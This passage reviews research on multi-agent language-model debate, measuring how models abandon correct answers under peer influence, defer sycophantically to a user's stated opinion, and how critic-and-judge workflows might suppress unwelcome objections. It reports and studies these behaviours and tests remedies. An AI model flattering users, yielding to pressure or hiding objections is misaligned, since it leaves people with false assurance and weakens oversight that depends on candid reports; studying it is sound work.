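### Right answers lost in mixed groups

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a majority vote after debate with a stronger baseline, a majority vote on the same models' first answers. Their groups of three combined GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B in all ten possible ways. Each group debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions, repeated five times.

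On CommonsenseQA, the vote was less accurate after debate in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Debate also lowered accuracy in seven groups on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and in four groups on school mathematics. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The accuracy of a group of three copies of GPT-4o mini changed by less than a point on every test, so the losses were mainly in groups with weaker models.

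Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Debaters changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and this gap widened in the second round. A debater was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it.

Wynn and colleagues did not ask the models to reconsider alone, so what looks like social pressure may have another cause. Huang and colleagues found that self-review alone made GPT-3.5 abandon many right answers to everyday-knowledge questions, so some of the losses on CommonsenseQA might have occurred without any debate. The link with isolation is also ambiguous, because a question is usually hard when no other model shares a model's answer, and the model may be unsure on hard questions regardless of the other answers.

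### Ten copies, with and without each other's answers

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with lone revision. Ten copies of one small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions. In debate, each copy received the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In lone revision, each copy received only its own previous answer. In the third condition, each copy received reasoning about unrelated problems, to control for the effect of a longer prompt. A majority vote decided the result each time.

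The researchers used difficult questions from five academic subjects and school mathematics problems containing unusually large numbers. Qwen answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems, and every other test used 100 questions. They ran each test three times. The table shows the percentage of correct votes after the second revision.

| Model and questions | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Lone revision |
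|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, academic | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, academic | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored below lone revision in all six rows, although neither difference was significant for Llama. According to the paper, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as lone revision (its token counts give a minimum of 2.2), mostly because each copy must read the output of nine others. A single Qwen copy prompted to work carefully also scored 66.7% on the academic questions, using 619 tokens per question compared with 17,401 for debate.

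On mathematics, reading about unrelated problems helped Qwen more than reading about the problem at hand. The unrelated reasoning was mathematics that looked sound and may have contained useful steps, so this doesn't mean that any text would have helped.

Accuracy can fall for reasons other than conformity, as Ministral's mathematics results suggest. In the final round, its copies dropped 70% of the correct answers they still had. If they had been giving way to a majority, they would have ended up agreeing more, but the share of copies that gave the most common answer was lower after debate (42%) than after lone revision (55%). Ministral seems to have had trouble following the long prompt.

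Output limits can also make debate look less effective than it is. In an earlier run on the academic questions, the researchers limited replies to 350 tokens, and 82% of Ministral's replies in the last round of debate were cut off before reaching an answer. Debate trailed lone revision by 26 points in that run, compared with 3.3 points when the limit was 1,024 tokens.

The paper gives enough detail to apply the test directly to Qwen on mathematics. In the final round, copies of the 7B model abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in debate and 6.2% when revising alone, so the rate in debate roughly matched the model's own instability. In a smaller test on 100 problems, copies of Qwen2.5 32B abandoned none in debate and 1.7% alone. But these figures cover only the last of the two revisions, and copies that readily give way may already have done so in the first.

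A model trained to reason at length did better. Ten copies of Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched on scored 90% on 100 academic questions after debating and 87% after revising their answers alone. In mathematics, however, they scored slightly lower after debating (72.0% against 73.6%). The copies rarely changed their answers. When they first read each other's replies to the academic questions, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong.

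### Separating other models' influence from second thoughts

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, compared lone and group revision for each individual answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers used 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 first answers. They then made three separate calls from each first answer, all with the same request to reconsider:

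- In the first call, the copy saw only its own earlier answer. It changed its answer 37.0% of the time.
- In the second, it also saw which options the other four copies had chosen, and changed 46.8% of the time.
- In the third, it also read the others' reasoning, and changed 50.6% of the time.

More than a third of the answers therefore changed when the copies reconsidered alone. Copies changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing the others' positions. In 1,342 of those cases (55.1%), the same copy also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer.

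Hao and colleagues count a change as *strict conformity* only if the copy kept its answer when alone, then switched to an option that another copy had chosen. Of the 2,436 changes, 960 (39.4%) met this definition. In another 134, the copy kept its answer when alone but switched to an option that no other copy had chosen. An experiment that didn't also run each copy alone might have attributed all 2,436 changes to the influence of other copies, about two and a half times the strict count.

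Even the strict count may include some chance. Another 581 copies did the opposite, changing their answer when alone but keeping it after seeing the others' positions. The others' support may have led some of them to keep their answer, but GPT-4o also varies between identical calls. Across three calls with the same prompt on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22.4% of pairs of answers differed. Seeing the others' positions produced a net increase of 513 changes, or 21% of the 2,436. The 55.1% also does not prove that the others had no influence on those copies, since what they saw may have affected which answer some of them changed to.

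Hao and colleagues' counts and accuracy figures also make it possible to test whether the group amplified errors and corrections.

| | Alone | After seeing the others' positions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, out of 1,918 | 452 (23.6%) | at least 501 (26.1%) |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 3,282 | 727 (22.2%) | at least 896 (27.3%) |

Both rates rose, so the group amplified both errors and corrections. The cases of strict conformity included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another.

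Wynn and colleagues, by contrast, saw more right answers lost than wrong ones corrected, but they counted every question, including easy ones that most models got right at first, which left little room for improvement. Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the copies disagreed, where just 36.9% of first answers were right.

The extra corrections did not improve the group's final answers. A majority vote of the first answers was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions. This rose to 77.35% after the copies revised their answers, whether they worked alone or read each other's reasoning. Reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens and, compared with revising alone, changed 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

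These proportions do not hold for other models. On questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing the others' positions lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.8%. The earlier studies therefore overstate conformity if every change counts as giving way, but subtracting 55% from their figures would not correct them.

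### Following numbers and following reasons

Hao and colleagues also used the lone calls to identify right answers that a copy would keep on its own. They then measured how often the copy switched from these to another copy's wrong answer.

| Other copies that shared the right answer | Switched after seeing positions | Switched after also reading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 95.9% |
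| One | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| Two | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| Three | 6.3% | 6.5% |

The first row covers 98 cases in which one copy was right and four were wrong. Debate could improve most on a vote in these cases, but in 94 of them the copy with the right answer gave it up after reading the other copies' reasoning.

The copies responded to whether an answer was right as well as to how many other copies supported it. Hao and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equal support, in cases where at least one other copy had the right answer. The copies gave up wrong answers for right ones 8 to 9 points more often than the reverse. In a separate test, the researchers took 250 wrong answers that copies had kept after revising alone, and controlled which options the other four copies appeared to have chosen. The copy usually switched to the right answer only when at least two of the four appeared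 to have chosen it. It switched 5.6% of the time with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

A bad reason can also be persuasive. In another experiment, a model received a right answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and a wrong answer from one other model. The wrong answer came with nothing else, with a claim that it was correct, with vague text that could defend any option, or with a plausible but false explanation written for that question. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer.

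| Presentation of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Vague text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible false explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Every model was most likely to adopt the wrong answer when given the false explanation. Vague text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt it but DeepSeek less likely, perhaps because DeepSeek treated an empty argument as evidence that the answer was wrong.

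The rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues built the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving up right answers. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the other two models are generally harder to mislead. GPT-4o had actually given the right answer assigned to it in only 253 of the cases, so in many of the rest the "other" model was repeating GPT-4o's own mistake.

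Still, the results make it harder to blame conformity alone. A model that accepts a plausible false argument has misjudged the argument, and telling the model to be less agreeable may not help.

### Prompts that ask for independence

Three of the studies tried to change how readily models agree by changing their instructions. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts for debaters, ranging from a "peacemaker" to a "troublemaker". The peacemaker's main goal was to please the other debaters, even at the cost of accuracy. Despite its name, the troublemaker was only told to put accuracy and honesty first and not to change its views to please others.

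Two Qwen models debating CommonsenseQA questions scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on the combination of prompts, compared with 83.6% without these prompts. They did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen model paired with a Llama model scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. Yao and colleagues still recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, which worked best in some of their other groups.

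Some of the best combination's lead is probably due to luck, since the researchers picked it from 45 or 81 settings they had tried on the same questions. No combination in these two-model debates reached the 85.5% that one Qwen model scored alone. A prompt that makes models more agreeable can clearly do harm, but there is much less evidence that asking them to be independent helps much.

The same range of prompts barely affected the judge. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy stayed at around 86–87% whether the prompt told it to insist on the correct answer or to please the debaters. This may be because a judge told to please two debaters who disagree has no reason to favour either one. This result does not show that judges resist pressure when the debaters agree.

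Wynn and colleagues tested whether an incentive would make debaters abandon fewer right answers. Survey researchers have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for being right. The prompt therefore told each debater that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The incentive did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that debaters abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more.

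The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about training models with real rewards for correctness. The prompt also relies on debaters knowing they are wrong when they agree. If a debater treats the others' answers as evidence, an instruction to be right gives it no reason to ignore them.

Hao and colleagues used a more specific instruction. They told copies not to change their answers merely because others disagreed, but only if they could identify a concrete fault in their own answer and explain why the alternative was better. They first gave this instruction to copies with stable right answers that seemed most at risk of switching to a wrong one. The share of right answers abandoned fell from 52.7% to 39.1%. But the researchers selected these copies using the answer key, which a working system could not do.

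They then selected, without using the key, the fifth of the copies that seemed most likely to adopt another copy's answer. The instruction made these copies switch answers less often, but not more selectively. It reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

### Detecting conformity without known answers

A team reviewing its own designs has no answer key, so it can't count how often models abandon right answers. Several measures need no answer key because they use only the models' behavior during the debate, but not all of them measure conformity.

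One way to measure whether debating models give way to each other is to have another model read the debate and rate it. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate each debater from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the CommonsenseQA debates, these ratings had a correlation of 0.902 with the abandonment rate. The researchers take this as a sign that debaters lose right answers through superficial agreement.

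But some of the correlation comes from the rating prompt itself, which tells GPT-5 mini to look for signs that a debater changed its response to match the others. A debater that drops a right answer for its opponent's wrong one has done this by definition, so the same event can raise both numbers. The measure isn't entirely circular, because the prompt also asks whether the debater reasoned independently. A fairer test would have the rater judge the reasoning without knowing whether the answer had changed. For judges, the corresponding correlation was 0.639.

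Another measure counts how many models hold the majority's answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna report a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%. They describe it as the probability that a copy abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common answer among the others, but elsewhere in the paper they define it as the share of all copies whose answer matches the majority's, including copies that never changed their answer.

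The numbers fit this second definition. The 85.5% is for Qwen2.5 7B on the academic questions, where on average 87.2% of the copies already shared the most common answer before reading anything. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B had a rate of 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of its answers changed. So a high rate may simply mean that the copies agreed from the start.

For Llama on mathematics and Qwen on the academic questions, debate produced more agreement than lone revision but no higher accuracy. An average of 67.6% of Llama copies gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 46.5% after lone revision. For Qwen, the figures were 90.1% and 81.7%. When each Qwen copy could read only two others instead of nine, agreement fell to 81.6% but accuracy stayed at 60.7%. Most of the extra agreement was therefore not a sign that the answers had become more reliable.

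The strict test used by Hao and colleagues doesn't need known answers either. A team can save each model's first answer, ask the model to reconsider it once alone and once after seeing the other models' answers, and count the switches that occur only in the second case. Repeating the request to reconsider alone would show how many of those switches to expect by chance.

The researchers also predicted conformity before the models had read each other's answers. They trained a simple statistical model on nine features of the first answers, such as how many other copies agreed and how confident the copy was. Given one copy that later adopted another's answer and one that did not, the statistical model rated the first as more likely to conform about 80% of the time. It was less accurate at predicting harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, where the figure fell to 66%.

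The same comparison could test an assigned critic. A team would ask the critic to recheck a finding alone, and separately after reading a rebuttal that contains no evidence. If the critic withdraws more real findings in the second case, the rebuttals make it more likely to give way. None of the four studies included this test, so there is no rate to compare with the individual cases of false consensus that Qiu and Gill saw in code review.

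## Whether a user's opinion sways the critics and the judge

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for an order service and says they would like to keep the database on one machine, because they have run it that way for years. They also ask the workflow to challenge the design. A critic that objects to using one machine is then disagreeing with its user. This problem is separate from conformity between models, because every model could defer to the owner without seeing the other models' output.

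### How the preference reaches each model

The critic normally reads the owner's request to get the requirements. One sentence in this request could be either a requirement or a preference. The critic should accept the single machine as a constraint if the owner can afford only one, but not if they merely like the arrangement.

A critic can learn what the user wants even if it sees only the draft and not the user's request. The author model has read the request and may describe the design as the simple setup the user asked for. A critic that runs as a subagent starts without the conversation history, but the main agent writes its instructions, perhaps after twenty messages in which the user praised the idea. If those instructions ask the critic to confirm that one database is enough, it can infer which answer the user wants.

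The judge can pick up the preference from any of these texts or from its own instructions. If it is instructed to respect decisions the owner has already made, it may dismiss the finding about the nightly backup without weighing it. Even if the judge rules correctly, the model that writes the final report can present a serious fault as a minor suggestion.

Each study below tests part of this path, but none follows a user's preference through a workflow with an author model, a critic and a judge.

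### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics, first without an opinion and then with the user's opinion of the text in the prompt. They measured *feedback positivity*, the share of texts for which the second feedback was more positive than the first. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%, but the feedback consistently moved towards the stated opinion.

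*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) repeated the test on an open model, Starling-LM, with 100 poems. Feedback positivity was 70% when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it. A user's dislike moved positivity much further from 50% than a user's liking did, so an owner's opinion may also add complaints. For example, an owner who dislikes message queues might receive a long list of faults in the queue. But the measure counts only which feedback was more positive, so it can't show whether the model left out a specific fault or just changed its tone.

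Judges may have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues also examined preference models, which predict human ratings during training and so work much like a judge that compares answers. Both people and preference models sometimes passed over a correct answer in favor of a convincingly written one that agreed with the user.

### What current models do

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages, pushing back or repeating a request depending on the replies. A judge model checked 390 of these conversations for unwarranted agreement, praise or advice in the user's favour. It found at least one instance in 26.2% of Grok 4.6's conversations, 27.4% of GPT-6 Astra's, 55.1% of GLM 5.3's and 64.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. About a third of these failures changed the substance of a reply, while the rest were limited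 to a clause or so.

The researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This made the test harder, so these rates don't represent everyday use. DeepSeek was also one of the eight models, so its rate of 42.3% is probably too high relative to the others.

The paper reports that sycophancy builds up during a conversation, because 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. With five replies per conversation, 80% would come after the first if every reply were equally likely to fail, so the build-up is smaller than the 94% figure suggests.

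A test without repeated pressure gave a more favourable result. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used posts from people who described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged each case twice, once as the person told it and once in a neutral third-person version. A case scores 1 if the model blames the person more in the neutral version, 0 if less, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. If a model is harsher in 12 of 100 neutral versions, milder in 8 and unchanged in 80, it averages 0.52.

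GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not tend overall to side with the person telling the story. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, averaged 0.56. An average near 0.5 could still come from shifts in opposite directions that cancel out.

The two studies are compatible if current models mostly resist an opinion they read once but give way when a user keeps pressing. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different models and tasks. If it is right, a critic that receives one request is less likely to be swayed than an assistant that has argued with the owner for an hour.

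### When a group discusses the user's mistake

*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion helps models resist a user who is wrong. The user claimed that a randomly chosen wrong option was the answer to a multiple-choice question. Six small Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each said whether the claim was correct. Then, over five rounds, they read one another's one-word verdicts and could change their own.

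The researchers used three measures of agreement with the user. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without being given the user's opinion, and 80 of its answers differ from the user's.

- The *agreement rate* is the share of all the claims that the model endorses. If it endorses 26 of the 100, the rate is 26%.
- *Stance-change sycophancy* counts only the 80 questions on which the model's own answer differed. If it endorses the user's claim on 12 of these, the score is 15%.
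- *Confident sycophancy* covers the same 80 questions but averages the probability that the model assigns to the reply "correct". A model that assigned 40% every time would score 40% even if it never endorsed a claim.

The second and third measures may include changes that the user didn't cause. The model first chose among four options and later gave a yes-or-no verdict on one of them. This change of format alone could alter its answer. A control would present the same claim without attributing it to anyone.

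When the models had no information about each other's records, their accuracy fell over the rounds. Because the user was always wrong, this means the models endorsed the false claims more often after discussion than they had alone. Kasprova and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies sycophancy. However, they did not have each model reconsider its answer alone, so reconsideration itself may account for part of the drop. The models also exchanged no reasons, so a model that identified a claim as false couldn't explain why to the others.

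The researchers then told the models how sycophantic their peers were. They measured how readily each model endorsed wrong claims on a separate set of questions, then labeled the model from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". When the labels were based on the models' solo answers, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose by 10.5 percentage points. In 15 other subjects, Kasprova and colleagues found a gain of 14 points.

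The test can't show that the labels improved the models' judgment, because "incorrect" was always the right verdict. A group that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The prompt also defined a sycophantic model as one that tended to validate "the user's incorrect stance", which hints at the answer. Random labels generally reduced endorsement too, though by less than the real ones, so the hint probably accounts for some of the gain. A fair test would include users who are right, to see whether the labels make the group reject their claims as well.

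The labels' effect on which models influenced which was also less consistent than the paper suggests. The smallest Llama model accounted for 24% of the larger Llama's switches without labels and 15% with them, but its share of the switches by two of the Qwen models stayed at 27%.

### The same argument in conversation and side by side

A workflow can show a model an objection either as a reply in a conversation or as one of two texts to compare. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether this choice affects the verdict. They took questions on which two models disagreed and showed the first model the second one's full argument. In one condition, the argument arrived as the user's next message. In the other, the first model acted as a judge and received both answers at once. The first model's original answer was right in about half the cases, and the second model's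 was right in the rest.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, conversation | Right answers abandoned, judge | Wrong answers corrected, conversation | Wrong answers corrected, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
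| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the opposing argument more often when it came from the user than when they judged the arguments side by side, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. But the seven accepted both right and wrong arguments more often from the user, so judging side by side did not make most of them more accurate. From these figures, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout picked the right answer about 7 points more often as judges. The other six models' accuracy in the two conditions was within 2 points.

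The better arrangement therefore depends on how often the user is right. If the average rates in the table stayed the same but the user's objections were wrong four times in five, the models would reach the right answer 66% of the time as judges and 57% in conversation. If the objections were right four times in five, the figures would be 58% and 64%. Someone who asks a workflow to challenge their design presumably wants protection in case they are wrong, which favours using the models as judges.

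A confident assertion swayed the models more than an argument did. On average, they switched to the user's option 84.5% of the time when the user wrote only that the answer "should be" that option, and 24.1% of the time when the user presented it neutrally and asked the model to assess it. Neither message contained a reason. Some models may have read the first as an instruction about what to write, and an owner's "the database should be on one machine" could be read the same way. Kim and Khashabi tested eight models, all now old, and used only multiple-choice questions.

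### Why the arrangement matters

None of these studies measured how often a critic or judge suppresses an objection because it would displease the user. If, for illustration, each model did so 30% of the time, independently of the others, one model reporting directly to the owner would raise an unwelcome objection 70% of the time. An objection that had to pass both a critic and a judge would reach the owner 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If three critics each reported directly to the owner, at least one would raise the objection 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the time.

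The models may not be independent, because they all read about the same preference. In the middle column of this table, the models either all raise or all suppress each of 60% of the objections. They react independently to the rest.

| Arrangement | Independent | Alike on 60% | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Critic, then judge | 49% | 61.6% | 70% |
| Three critics | 97.3% | 80.9% | 70% |
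| Three critics, then judge | 68.1% | 69.2% | 70% |

When critics react alike to a user's opinion, the gain from using three of them falls from 27.3 points to 10.9. Adding a judge eliminates the gain, because a single model can again suppress the objection.

Critics from different developers may not be independent. *Not Just RLHF*, by Kumarappan and Mujoo, reports that models from four families are all vulnerable to how a message is framed and how strongly others agree, even before developers train them on human feedback. But two critics with this same general tendency could each suppress 30% of objections and still suppress different ones.

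When three critics report directly to the owner, the owner also gets more false findings. The critic in the earlier 40-point design returned 3.6 false findings on average, so three such critics could return almost 11, counting duplicates.

### Remedies and their evidence

The most direct remedy is to have a person or a model rewrite the request as a neutral brief that keeps the constraints and leaves out the owner's opinions. Isley and colleagues tested a similar change with their third-person versions, and it made almost no difference to the three newest models. The rewrite may matter more when the owner states a preference forcefully. A careless rewrite could also delete a real constraint, and the critic would then call for a standby machine that the owner can't afford.

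Hiding who wrote the design is a separate step. In the medical study, removing names did little to stop judges from favouring their own answers, but a critic may criticise a design less if it is told the owner wrote it, which would be a different bias. The 2026 studies in this section did not vary authorship. A team could test for this bias by submitting the same flawed design with and without the owner's name.

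Giving each critic a fresh context keeps out the owner's repeated pressure. The late failures in FIGS suggest this may help, and Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as an evaluation. Neither study compared the same critic with and without an owner's earlier messages. A fresh context also helps little if the main agent's instructions reveal the preferred answer.

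A direct test of asking for a comparison gave the mixed results described above. For the order service, the judge would receive the single-database design and one with a standby copy, along with the costs of each and no sign of which the owner prefers. This works only if someone has drafted the alternative.

Telling models to put accuracy first can also help. When Pulipaka and colleagues did this, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The models did not start ignoring good evidence from the user, but they more often ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings. That hardly matters for a critic whose findings go to an author model. However, the researchers did not count invented objections, which are the usual side effect of telling a critic to be strict.

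The final report to the owner can be tactful without changing the verdict. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more warmly with the person's view, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning it began to side with the person. When it wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, the score was 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern. A workflow can record the judge's rulings before another call writes the report, then check that every upheld finding appears in the report.

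None of these studies tested showing the owner the objections the judge overruled. In the illustration with independent models, showing them would bring the chance that an objection from three critics reaches the owner back up from 68.1% to 97.3%. The report could list these objections separately, each with the judge's reason, so that they don't bury the findings the judge upheld. The owner may still keep the single database, but would know that a disk failure could lose a day's orders.
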